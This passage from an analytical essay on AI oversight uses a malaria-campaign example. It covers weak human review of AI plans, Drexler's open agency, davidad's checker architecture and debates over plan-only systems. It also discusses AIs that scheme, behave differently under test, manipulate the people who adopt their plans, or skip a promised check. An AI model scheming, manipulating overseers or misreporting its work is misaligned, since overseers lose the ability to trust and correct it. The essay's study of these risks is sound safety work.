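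Drafters have improved a great deal since GPT-3.5. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) reports that, on the same 200 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans, not counting 16 that the software couldn't read, and GPT-5-mini produced five. If reviewers catch one faulty plan in ten, about 46 of the older model's faulty plans would get past them, but only four or five of the newer model's. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the drafter. The reviewers would be no better at catching faults, and they would see too few to get much practice.

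Perhaps reviewers just need the right prompt. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft. They planted one error in each of three plans: a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps. Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to state the assumptions behind a step in the plan. Others had to say what would happen if the most important step failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked a button to continue.

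The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, but the difference was statistically significant only when compared with the group that imagined a failure, not with the people who had just clicked the button. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, the result reversed, and the odds of an accurate verdict were less than half as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt. The experiment therefore gives the health agency little reason to expect that a question about assumptions will make a careless review more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar result for checking what an AI agent has already done. A display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

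People may not pick the more useful draft, even if comparing drafts is easier than finding faults in one. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), 126 people used AI-written plans to answer multi-step questions and also said which plans they preferred. They succeeded about as often with plans they disliked as with plans they liked. Their preferences followed surface features such as brevity, which did not predict whether a plan would help. If the same is true of malaria plans, the 3 bits the agency contributes by picking one of eight drafts may not make the campaign any more likely to succeed.

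All these participants were reviewing short plans for jobs that meant little to them. Professional programmers have more at stake when they review plans from AI coding agents, which now often wait for approval of a plan before changing any code. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners about this. Six described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or waving them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the code later. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

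The practitioners also described faults that even careful reading would not have revealed. One plan depended on a connection that another team's network rules made impossible, and those rules were recorded only deep in that team's documentation. Another practitioner described constraints that existed only in somebody's head. The health agency has an advantage here if its staff know things about the island that nobody has written down, such as which fishing crews land on open beaches at night. But they can supply that knowledge only if the plan gives them a reason to think of it.

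Felder and colleagues then built a review tool that displays a plan's assumptions, decisions and tests separately and lets the reviewer comment on each. Sixteen people with programming experience used it for one new feature in an unfamiliar application and used their coding agent's ordinary planning mode for another. They spent an average of 18 minutes reviewing and revising a plan with the tool and about 8 without it. They made 83 separate requests and comments with it and 54 without it, and more of those made with the tool concerned what the software should do and how to test it. In seven of the 32 sessions, though, the reviewer asked for nothing.

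The researchers planted no errors, so the experiment can't show how many flaws the reviewers would have caught. It does show that the agents later carried out 31 of the 33 checkable commitments that reviewers had added with the tool, but only 11 of 18 in the ordinary mode. One agent agreed to compare its finished work with every requirement but never did. For the health agency, this means that correcting the plan does little good unless somebody checks that the executor follows the correction.

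All 32 finished programs passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, and so did 16 that agents had written without any plan. So for features of this size, the tests don't show that human review made the software work better. The reviewers were more willing to let the agent proceed after using the tool, although they scored no better on a quiz about the code and the plan. That extra confidence would be more dangerous in a malaria campaign, because the agency can't return the island to the state it was in last year if the plan turns out to have neglected the ports.

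## Can the regress end in an unbounded planner?

The simplest way to end the regress is to let one planner do all the planning and consider any means. The health agency gives the planner the aim of eliminating malaria, and the planner decides which questions to ask, which tasks to run and in what order, so nobody else has to arrange its work. But people chose bounded tasks to avoid giving an AI this much freedom, so the agency would want to limit the planner in some other way.

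### Three kinds of limit

An agency can limit how long a planner computes, how far ahead it plans, and which means it may consider (its scope). For the purposes of the regress, a planner is unbounded if its scope has no limit.

Suppose the agency gives the planner one hour of computing and tells it to count only the malaria cases that clinics record before the end of next year. Even within these strict limits, the planner can propose anything that lowers the count, such as bed nets, a gene drive, closing the ports to fishing boats, or a rule under which clinics record fewer fevers as malaria. The short horizon makes some of these look better than they are, because much of the harm from a closed port or a hidden epidemic would come after the count ends.

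Limiting the computing time restricts how many plans the planner examines, but not which ones. A planner that examines a billion of the roughly 10³⁴ possible malaria plans covers only one in 10²⁵, but a good search method will direct it to the most promising sequences, however strange they are. If the agency instead allows only 12 of the 50 kinds of task, the planner can't use the other 38 however long it runs, though the campaign may need one of them.

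A planner can also be limited only in scope. A program that runs day and night, scheduling drug deliveries for the next ten years, has a long horizon and plenty of computing time, but it can't propose anything except deliveries.

### Why a written plan may still need a planner

The agency might hope to use an unbounded planner once, keep the document it writes and switch the planner off. The document would then have to tell the staff how to respond to anything that happened over the next ten years.

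AI researchers debated a similar idea in the 1980s. They proposed "universal plans", which assign an action to every situation that a machine might meet, so that it only has to look up its current situation in a table. Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, argued in 1989 that the table would usually be far too large. If a machine has n sensors that each report yes or no, it can meet 2ⁿ situations. If it also has a possible actions, which it can take in any combination, the number of universal plans is

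(2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ)

Ginsberg compared this with the number of electronic circuits that could store a plan. With g simple logic gates, one can build at most

16ᵍ × (g + n)^(2g + a)

different circuits. For example, ten sensors and a single action allow 2¹⁰²⁴ plans, but there are at most about 2⁴⁴⁵ circuits with 30 gates, so hardly any of the plans fit into a circuit that small. In general, a typical universal plan needs on the order of 2ⁿ gates, and each extra sensor roughly doubles the number.

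The agency can do a similar count. Suppose the right next step depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the northern mosquitoes resist the insecticide and whether the ferry is running. These facts can combine into 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, situations. At one line per situation and 50 lines per page, a plan covering them all would take about 21,000 pages. A 12-page plan has 600 lines, which is enough for nine such facts (512 situations) but not for ten (1,024).

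One way to shorten the table is to let an entry read "Think about your current situation and decide what to do next." Ginsberg pointed out that this is more or less what conventional planning already does. The entry shortens the table only because the machine can still call a planner.

He illustrated the need for one with the example of a person trying to stack two blocks while a baby keeps moving the first. After a while, the person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. The best choice depends on many details, including whose baby it is, and nobody would have thought to put them all in a table.

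The count applies to a typical plan out of all the possible ones, but useful plans often follow a pattern and so can be short. "Spray the district with the most cases" covers a million situations in one line. Ginsberg also did not object to planning for every reasonably likely contingency. He concluded that the machine must then either replan when something unexpected happens or remain permanently limited by what its designers foresaw, like the clerk who neglects the ports every January.

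The problem also affects oracles, which are systems that only answer questions. In an online discussion, one commenter pointed out that an oracle can't list all its moves at the start of a chess game, because the right moves depend on the opponent's replies. If people ask an oracle for a plan for a very hard goal, it may find no plan or run out of time and memory. It may also return a plan that involves running a reasoner, or ask people to keep sending it observations so it can recommend one step at a time. People then need to be able to trust either that reasoner or the oracle itself, which is now directing events. The commenter allowed that some large goals, perhaps including a cure for cancer, might need neither a reasoner nor step-by-step advice.

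*Tools want to become agents* gives another reason to expect a reasoner in the plan. The best plan makes good use of everything its owner has, and the AI is one of the owner's most useful resources. Step 3 of the health agency's new plan might be to let the AI reassign the spraying crews every night, in which case approving the plan would also mean approving a planner.

The agency can avoid the enormous table by asking for a plan for the next three months, carrying it out, reporting the results and asking again. Suppose each quarter can go well, badly or somewhere in between. A complete ten-year plan would have to cover 3⁴⁰ (about 10¹⁹) possible histories. Forty quarterly plans with three branches each have only 120 branches in total.

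This resembles the routine that Yudkowsky sketched for genies, in which people observe the results of one request before they make the next. But a planner still needs a long horizon to write a short plan, because one that optimised only for the coming quarter would never spend it on a trial of bed nets whose benefits come two years later. If one planner writes all 40 plans with the same ten-year aim, it is directing the whole campaign with 39 pauses. The pauses are valuable if people use them to look for problems and can recognise them.

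### Systems that only state plans

In September 2021, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, suggested to Yudkowsky that an AI might become much better than people at making plans and only write them down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked how the AI would select the plans. He thought that if it searches for actions that lead to a particular outcome, the dangerous work is done before anyone reads the plan. For example, when an AI designs a strand of DNA, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the AI sends the design to a laboratory or a person retypes it in an email.

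Ngo then proposed a planner that works on hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and might be somewhat safer, but said that if somebody described the real world to the planner and called it hypothetical, the same system would be planning for the real world. He compared the proposal to building an AI that drives red cars very well and expecting it to be unable to drive blue ones.

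Ngo next suggested letting the system output only a short, high-level plan. He hoped training could produce a planner that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1% would be lethal if the system could design nanotechnology and spent that time working out how to kill its operators. He also pointed out that a safe high-level plan is easy to produce, since anyone can write "go save the world". Useful plans are hard to find, and he thought the danger comes from the ability to find them.

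Ngo argued more generally that an AI need not have the same mix of abilities as a person. Evolution shaped people to survive and compete, whereas developers might train an AI only on scientific problems that take hours or days. Such an AI could understand science very well and still lose track of what it was doing if it ran for a month. Yudkowsky thought a limited attention span was a sensible precaution, but he didn't think all the obvious precautions together would make the problem safe. He recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (fragments of words) and could then handle about 4,000.

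Yudkowsky accepted that some very capable systems might lack general goal-pursuit. He thought developers could plausibly build a superhuman theorem-prover of this kind, but he knew of no proof that would save the world, which was also the problem with Arbital's proof-only oracle.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, continued the discussion with Yudkowsky that November. Shah agreed that plans with a very large impact require reasoning about consequences. But he argued that a system that only states plans would need more intelligence to cause a catastrophe than one that acts, because its plan has to be complicated enough that the people carrying it out don't notice where it leads. He thought this difference might keep people safe until AI was capable enough to do what they needed. He also thought that reasoning about consequences was frightening only if it had a bad aim. Yudkowsky replied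 that only stating plans was not significantly safer if the plans were powerful enough to save the world once people carried them out, and that a system whose plans were much weaker than that would be practically useless.

Yudkowsky had in mind feats that no group of people could plan. The malaria campaign is easier, since human planners have already eliminated the disease in some countries. A plan moderately better than the staff's own could save several years, and the staff could probably follow most of the reasoning. Shah's argument is fairly convincing for a plan like this. It is weaker if the agency demands elimination in three years at a tenth of the cost, because the plan would have to rely on steps whose purpose the staff might not understand.

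### The pressure to let the planner act

Even if a system that only states plans is safer, its owners may let it act on them. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AIs which only give advice will lose out to AIs that act, partly because waiting for humans slows decisions down. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the time each decision takes, even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the process by a factor of at most 1/h. A trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay can never become more than twice as fast, which would be a crippling disadvantage against a fully automated rival.

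Gwern also thinks that human overseers eventually make results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves the programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

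Gwern also argues that acting helps an AI learn. An adviser has to work with the data people supply, whereas an agent can decide what to find out next. In the malaria campaign, an agent could order a mosquito survey in the one district where the result would change the plan. An agent can also do whatever an adviser can, by only giving advice. Gwern therefore expects the best agents to be more intelligent than the best advisers, as well as faster.

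Customers also generally want results more than advice. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI laboratories are trying to make their systems more agentic because doing so makes business sense. *LLMs as a planning overhang* raises the concern that plan-writing tools could make future agents more dangerous, since those agents could use the tools' abilities immediately.

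This pressure is stronger for some decisions than for others. If a spraying season takes 12 months and the agency spends another month reviewing the next plan, abolishing the review would save only about 8% of the time. But if a crew responding to an outbreak needs two days to get approval and one day to travel, letting the AI send the crew itself would cut the response from three days to one. The agency is therefore likely to hand over small, frequent decisions first. It might never decide to give up control of its strategy, but a few hundred crew movements chosen by the AI may determine which districts the campaign neglects.

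Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters can slow the change. A public health agency also faces less competitive pressure than a trading firm, because no rival is trying to eliminate malaria on the same island first.

### Deferring to AI on strategy

People could also hand over strategy deliberately, after an AI has earned their trust. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt considers how AI developers might do this. He defines "deferring" as letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. He thinks this would be hugely risky and that getting more time for safety work would be much better. But if developers are in a great rush and can't get more time, he thinks deferring is probably their best option.

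Developers would first have to show that the AIs were not scheming, that is, secretly pursuing aims of their own while appearing to cooperate. A schemer would try to pass every other test, so passing those tests is weak evidence until scheming has been ruled out. Developers would also need to know that nobody had tampered with the training data and that the AIs didn't behave differently when they recognised a test.

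The AIs would then have to show good judgement on questions where feedback is poor or absent. Greenblatt suggests the level of top human experts as a reasonable target, though he isn't sure exactly what is enough. The AIs would also have to keep accepting correction and shutdown, even after doing work that would take people decades. He would leave people to decide long-run questions of value, such as how they should govern the Earth.

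These things are hard to test. Redwood Research suggests giving the AIs problems in fields that people understand better, or seeing whether they can reproduce unpublished research. Developers could also run a long trial, perhaps one month if they expected to defer to the AIs for five. At 50 times human speed, the AIs would do about four years of work in that month. But people might need years to check it, and Greenblatt doesn't expect such tests to provide high assurance.

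The health agency could test a planner on another country's old malaria campaign. The planner's training data would have to stop before the campaign began, so that it contained no record of what happened. Testing a new strategy on the island would take much longer, because mosquitoes would breed at the same rate even if the AI worked 50 times faster. A trial lasting a fifth of a ten-year campaign would take two years.

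The first AIs don't have to be perfect. Greenblatt hopes that a good enough first generation would make the next one wiser and better aligned, and so on. He puts the chance of success, given a good enough first generation, at perhaps more than 90%, even with a lead of only about a month over other risks. That estimate leaves out much of the problem, because developers still have to build a good enough first generation and know that they have one.

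People could also hand over strategy last, deferring to AIs on other work but making the strategic choices themselves until later AIs had shown they could make them well. The regress would end in human judgement at first, and in an unbounded planner after the handover. Greenblatt expects people to give up the strategic choices eventually, because human work could quickly become too slow to compete.

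Deferring to an AI planner gives up most of the original reason for using bounded tasks, which is that they limit the damage an AI can do even if it has bad aims or poor judgement. An AI that sets the strategy needs a broad instruction, such as "work out how to handle the risks from AI", instead of a series of small jobs. Redwood Research notes that making AIs short-sighted within each task doesn't particularly help with such an instruction. Developers could build one large system out of many short-sighted AIs, but it might be much less effective and have the problems of a bureaucracy whose employees think only about their own jobs.

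People would keep formal authority, since they would still have the right to stop or correct the AI, but real authority would pass to the AI, and people's safety would depend mainly on its aims and judgement. An AI that makes strategic decisions also has to weigh many of people's values. Yudkowsky wanted to build genies first partly to postpone the problem of specifying those values, and developers would have to solve more of that problem before they could safely defer to the AI.

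### What AI can finish alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a job an AI can complete without help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's "50%-task-completion time horizon" as the time people typically need for tasks the model completes with 50% success. A planner's horizon, by contrast, is how far into the future its plans extend, so a model with a METR horizon of one hour could still propose a plan for the next century.

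In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's results with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original results showed the horizon doubling every four months, and the update found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Suppose a model has a horizon of 25 hours, and writing the malaria plan would take one official 1,000 hours, or about six months. The horizon would have to double just over five times to reach 1,000 hours, which would take about 21 months at one doubling every four months.

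Reaching that horizon would not make the AI reliable enough to run the campaign. If each of the 20 tasks in the plan had an independent 50% chance of success and nobody corrected any failures, all 20 would succeed about once in a million campaigns. Most real campaigns would go better because people would notice some failures and many tasks would be easier. An agency that runs its campaign only once would still want much better odds than 50%.

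The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 25 hours could be as low as about 11 hours or as high as about 58.

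Ordinary work may also be harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real planning is as messy as the work inside those companies, 21 months is far too optimistic.

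Some of METR's newer tasks test the kind of judgement a strategist needs. Newsroom America describes two. In one, AI models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new tests of AI ability for METR's researchers to use, which meant deciding what was worth measuring and how to measure it. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful.

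## Can the regress end by separating plan-writing from plan evaluation?

An agency that won't let a planner run the campaign might still let it write plans, as long as the planner doesn't judge them or carry them out. The planner could then consider any means, so nobody would have to structure its thinking. Safety would have to come from what other people and systems do with the plans.

### Drexler's open agency

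The standard version of this idea comes from Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, an essay from early 2023. He contrasts it with a "unitary agent", a single system that has its own goals, makes its own plans (perhaps secretly) and acts on them. In an open agency, separate systems do these jobs and people choose between the results. The malaria campaign would go roughly like this:

1. The agency gives its goal as a prompt, which is a request with constraints, such as eliminating malaria within ten years on a fixed budget. The goal is part of the request, so the agency can change it by sending a new one.
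2. Several drafters, which are generative models like the ones behind chatbots, each write several different plans. The agency expects to throw most of them away.
3. Independent critics compare the plans and look for faults. One might check the costs and another the epidemiology.
4. People choose a plan after reading the critics' reports.
5. Separate executors carry it out in small steps, each with its own schedule and budget.
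6. Other systems monitor the results, and the agency revises the plan or asks for new drafts.

Drexler recommends this for work that needs many skills over a long period, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He does not object to a single agent driving a car or playing a board game.

Drexler says explicitly that the systems in an open agency don't have to be weak. The open-agency model describes roles, and "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so an arbitrarily capable AI could fill any role or all of them. The same AI might write a malaria plan under one prompt and criticise it under another. An executor that spends two weeks scheduling bed-net deliveries might be able to write the whole strategy. It is limited by the information, time and money it receives, and by having its work checked by something else. This makes an open agency very different from Dennett's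 team of ever stupider homunculi.

Somebody still has to design the arrangement, including how many drafters to use and what each critic should check. In *Role Architectures*, a follow-up from March 2023, Drexler is happy for AI to do this too: "Planning a workflow is an aspect of the workflow itself." That comes close to stating the planning regress, but it doesn't seem to trouble him. One good reason not to worry is that people can inspect the arrangement carefully once and then reuse it, like one of Russell and Subramanian's fixed programs, because much the same arrangement would work for malaria, a factory or a new drug.

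He also points out that proposing a long-term plan can be a short task, which a drafter can do with no memory of earlier drafts. A short task can still produce a dangerous plan, so the critics, the people and the small steps have to catch any flaws.

Drexler expects them to manage with AI systems that only usually do approximately what people want. No single proposal, evaluation or action should matter too much, because people can review each step and change course. That suits a trial of bed nets, but not the release of gene-drive mosquitoes, which nobody can take back once it is done. The agency would need to exclude such steps or review them far more heavily.

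It is also unclear how much of the choosing people would do. *Role Architectures* treats choice as a human function, with AI helping to evaluate and explain the options. But one commenter on Drexler's earlier essay worried that so many human decisions would make an open agency slow. Another replied that AI could also do the evaluating, using perhaps 10 to 20 times as much compute as a single system. An agency that followed this advice would save time by letting the AI that evaluates the options also choose among them.

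### A design service

Drexler had described a more detailed division of work in Section 26 of his 2019 report, using engineering design as the example. A person explains what they want in words, sketches and gestures. One component turns this into an informal concept, and another turns the concept into formal specifications and constraints. The core of the service then repeatedly proposes, simulates and scores designs. A shared library stores useful designs for later projects. Designs that pass a final screening and beat their competitors go into use, and experience with them improves the next round.

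Drexler notes that human engineers organise their work in the same general way, and that a single black-box system would have to do the same jobs, but hidden from view. In his version, no component is tasked with improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. He also sees human oversight as valuable, since finding out what people want is part of designing something for them.

The health agency could use this service to design a spraying drone, because engineers know how to simulate a drone and the agency can build one and fly it. The same approach would give a much weaker test of a plan for the whole campaign. The simulator would have to cover mosquitoes, fishing crews and elections over ten years, and a search through thousands of plans would tend to find ones that do better in the simulator than they would in reality.

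### Advice that gains nothing from persuasion

A drafter that has no power to act may still try to influence the people who do. In Section 25, Drexler argues that whether it tries depends on how its designers score its advice.

Suppose plan A would be worth 10 if the agency adopted it, but has only a 30% chance of adoption. Plan B would be worth 6 and has a 90% chance. A rejected plan is worth nothing. If the designers score each plan by its expected results, the scores are

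A: 0.3 × 10 = 3
B: 0.9 × 6 = 5.4

so the drafter does better with the worse plan. It can also raise its score by being persuasive. If playing down the side effects of an insecticide would raise plan A's chance of adoption to 60%, its score would double to 6 and it would overtake plan B.

Drexler proposes scoring the results *given* that the agency adopts the plan. Plan A then scores 10 and plan B scores 6, whatever their chances of adoption, so the drafter gains nothing by playing down the side effects. This solution is neat because it removes one of the rewards for manipulation without requiring anybody to detect it.

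But it works only if adoption is unrelated to the conditions in which the plan will run. Suppose plan C is worth 12 if the mainland is controlling its own malaria and 2 if it isn't. If the two are equally likely, plan C is worth 7 on average. But if the agency adopts it only when the mainland is controlling its malaria, its score given adoption is 12, and it beats plan A.

In one sense 12 is correct, since that is what the agency gets whenever it uses the plan. But the designers can go wrong if they use such scores to compare plans. Suppose plan D is worth 15 in good conditions and 5 in bad ones, and the agency adopts it in both, so its score is 10. Plan C then outscores plan D, although plan D is better in both conditions. A drafter trained on these scores would learn to write plans like C.

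It would also have a new reason to manipulate. If the agency always adopts plan C in good conditions and adopts it half the time in bad ones, the score is

(1 × 12 + 0.5 × 2) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 8.7

The drafter can raise this to 12 by scaring the agency away from the plan whenever conditions are bad. If the agency's only alternative then is to do nothing, it loses 2 each time it listens.

The designers could fix this by giving the two conditions equal weight, regardless of how often the agency adopts the plan in each, which gives plan C 7 and plan D 10. Statisticians distinguish the original score, which is the result when people *happen* to adopt a plan, from this new one, which is the result if something *made* them adopt it. To measure the new score from experience, the agency would have to adopt plans at random, which no government would do with a national campaign. Otherwise somebody has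 to forecast how each plan would turn out in conditions where the agency would never choose it, and errors in those forecasts would distort the drafter's incentives.

Scoring plans on the assumption that they will be adopted also doesn't prevent them from meeting a goal in a perverse way. If clinics' records were the measure of success, a plan that led clinics to record fewer fevers as malaria would still score well. Drexler accepts that people have to rely on the quality of the options and their assessment to avoid such plans. He also warns that competition between developers can bring persuasion back. If agencies buy whichever adviser they find most appealing, the market favors advisers whose plans are likely to be adopted, even if their training didn't reward this.

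### Proofs, estimates and checkers

Other designs also separate drafting from evaluation but use different kinds of evaluator. The most ambitious, proposed in David "davidad" Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), has three stages. In the first, people and AI systems build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and write down what the people affected want and want to avoid. In the second, an AI searches for a policy that does well in the model, and a checker tries to prove that the policy is safe. The policy acts in the real world only in the third stage.

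The model in the first stage is really a set of models, because nobody knows exactly how the world works. The checker looks for a limit on harm that holds in every one of them:

P(harm | policy, model) ≤ ε for every model in the set

Suppose three models of how people and mosquitoes move around the region put the chance of a malaria plan causing a drug-resistant outbreak at 0.2%, 0.5% and 4%. The average is about 1.6%, which is below a limit of 2%. Dalrymple's checker would still reject the plan because the third model's estimate is above the limit.

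The AI that searches for policies doesn't have to be trustworthy, because its suggestions may make the checker faster or slower but can't make it accept a false proof. The weak point is the model. One commenter, summarising part of the proposal, noted that any system able to find a suitable policy would also put adversarial pressure on the theorem, for example by exploiting something the model leaves out. The hope is that the trick would show up in at least one model in the set.

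Dalrymple listed other conditions the plan depends on. People must be able to understand a model that is accurate enough for the job and describe a set of bad outcomes whose absence would make catastrophe unlikely. The proofs must become feasible to check in time, and a time limit on the system must keep it from making irreversible changes. He thought that if any of these conditions failed, people would find out before using the system, so the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe.

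People have a smaller part in the choice than in Drexler's version. A "bargaining solver" picks one policy that balances the stated preferences of everyone involved, and representatives then compare it with the status quo and decide whether to deploy it. This is a take-it-or-leave-it offer like those Romer and Rosenthal studied, except that the proposer here works from the voters' preferences instead of its own.

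By March 2024, Dalrymple thought this draft had been largely superseded by Safeguarded AI, the programme he started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme first aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. Dalrymple later cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

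In the programme's current thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann moves the £18 million set aside for that training into tools for modelling and proof, and judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists total backing of £59 million and a cybersecurity funding round that is still open. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he is now technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

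Ammann lists epidemiology and drug supply chains as possible later applications. But she aims to make scientific models of this kind easier to audit, not to certify an AI that acts on them, and she expects that checking may have to shift from correctness to consistency. A malaria plan could be perfectly consistent with a model that contains no fishing boats. Ammann recognises the general problem that, as AI takes over more of the proving, people come to rely on the specifications and assumptions, and so have to understand and audit them carefully.

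In the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", an evaluator that gives probabilities instead of proofs. One part produces theories to explain the available data, and another uses them to answer questions, with an explicit measure of uncertainty. The system has no goals to pursue in the world. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and block the action if that chance is too high.

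This needs no formal model of the island, so the health agency could apply it to an ordinary written plan. It might well stop the gene drive. It would stop the combination of health cards, checkpoints and entry rules only if somebody had counted control over people's movement as a harm. A guardrail against harm also doesn't identify good plans, because a campaign that hurts nobody but barely reduces malaria would pass.

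Bengio's organisation, LawZero, is still developing the system. LawZero started in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that it has produced a formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that watches, judges and blocks other models. Fortin's *ALL IN 2026* (2026) reports that Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million dollars in September to speed up the work.

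"LLM-Modulo" frameworks, an earlier and simpler design that Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, are now mainly of historical interest. In these frameworks, a language model suggests a plan and external critics check it. Some critics are conventional programs that test the plan against a formal description of the problem. The system sends the critics' objections back to the language model, which tries again until the plan passes. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models could not plan reliably or check their own plans, so any guarantee had to come from outside the model.

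Language models have become much better planners since then, as Jaffe and Sherburn's results show, but the case for outside checkers holds even when the drafter is skilled. A program that correctly verifies that no spraying crew is in two places at once is just as useful when a very good drafter writes the timetable, though it can't determine whether March is the right month for the agency to start.

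### Too weak or too dangerous

Soares argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that if AI is separated into services, either the services lack the heart of intelligence and are too weak to matter, or one of them contains so much general intelligence that it has "a whole alignment problem (hard parts and all)" inside it. He addressed the argument to an "imaginary" Drexler and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one.

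Dalrymple replied that his architecture does have such a component, the planner in the second stage. Formal specifications give it the right objective, and the checker tests its output against them. He didn't mind the charge that this avoids the central problem, if that problem is building a system that people would be happy to defer to forever. He saw his proposal as a compromise for a period when time is short and the theory is unfinished.

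Another participant thought the central problem was to build a system that gains understanding people don't have and uses it to do something impressive without killing them. They saw this problem as less ambitious than the previous one, and therefore harder to avoid. Dalrymple answered that most of the scientific understanding in his first stage would come from organising what people already know. The faster-than-human ingenuity would go into engineering in the second stage, where the checker could examine the results.

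Drexler's model also accepts the second half of the dilemma, since it allows an arbitrarily capable system to fill any role. So Soares is right that separation doesn't make the drafter itself safe. A drafter with bad aims still has them while it writes, but separation makes those aims matter less because the drafter can affect the world only through a document that others will examine.

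## Is a strategic plan easier to judge than to write?

The health agency can safely accept malaria plans from a drafter it doesn't trust if somebody can tell the good drafts from the bad ones. Otherwise, the drafter effectively decides what happens on the island. Separating drafting from judging therefore helps only if judging a plan takes less ability than writing one. If it takes as much, the agency needs an evaluator as capable as the drafter, and has no more reason to trust the evaluator than the drafter.

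### Problems that come with a checker

Some problems are far easier to check than to solve. Suppose the agency has to assign 60 villages to the ten weeks of a spraying season without giving any crew two jobs at once. There are 10⁶⁰ ways to fill in the timetable, far too many to try one by one, but a computer can check any one of them in a fraction of a second. Similarly, a program can check every line of a formal proof, and its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. AI systems proved several major mathematical results in 2026, and mathematicians could rely on the machine-checked proofs without trusting the AI. They still had to read the theorem itself, since the program doesn't check whether it is the one they wanted.

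A strategic plan has no such program. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, distinguish closed-world tasks, where the rules for a valid answer are largely settled beforehand, from open-world tasks, where people still have to settle them. They look for gaps in four areas: what the request means, which evidence counts, which methods are acceptable and who has the authority to act. The malaria plan has gaps in all four. "Eliminate" might mean no cases at all, or no local infections for three years. Clinic records leave out people who never visit a clinic, so reviewers have to decide how much to rely on them. The agency may or may not allow spraying before a trial, and closing a port may need another ministry's permission.

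Armesto and Kolb measure each gap as a probability:

gap = 1 − P(this point is clear enough for the action in question)

They expect that where the gaps are large, closing them will help more than giving the AI more time to search. They haven't tested this, but it seems right for the malaria plan. Even a computer that examined all 10³⁴ sequences couldn't pick the best one until somebody decided how many closed ports to accept in exchange for a faster campaign. People often make such decisions only when they see a draft they dislike, so an evaluator may still be working out the criteria while applying them.

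### Plans that nobody can check

In a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky argued that people can't safely check any AI output powerful enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Nobody can prevent that today, so a plan to do it must rely on something the AI has worked out and people haven't. People then can't predict all the plan's results from their own knowledge. If they could, Yudkowsky argued, the AI would be much weaker than people in that field. He compared this to showing somebody in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on physical laws they don't know.

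People can often understand an idea they could never have had, so the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The thirteenth-century reader could wet a cloth, feel it cool as it dried, and learn the rest step by step. But learning this way takes time, and a reader who gets every lesson from the AI may learn only what makes its plan look good.

Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), called Yudkowsky's claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience, checking is much easier than creating in almost every field of research and development. John Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), guessed that this belief accounts for most of the difference between his views on AI and Christiano's.

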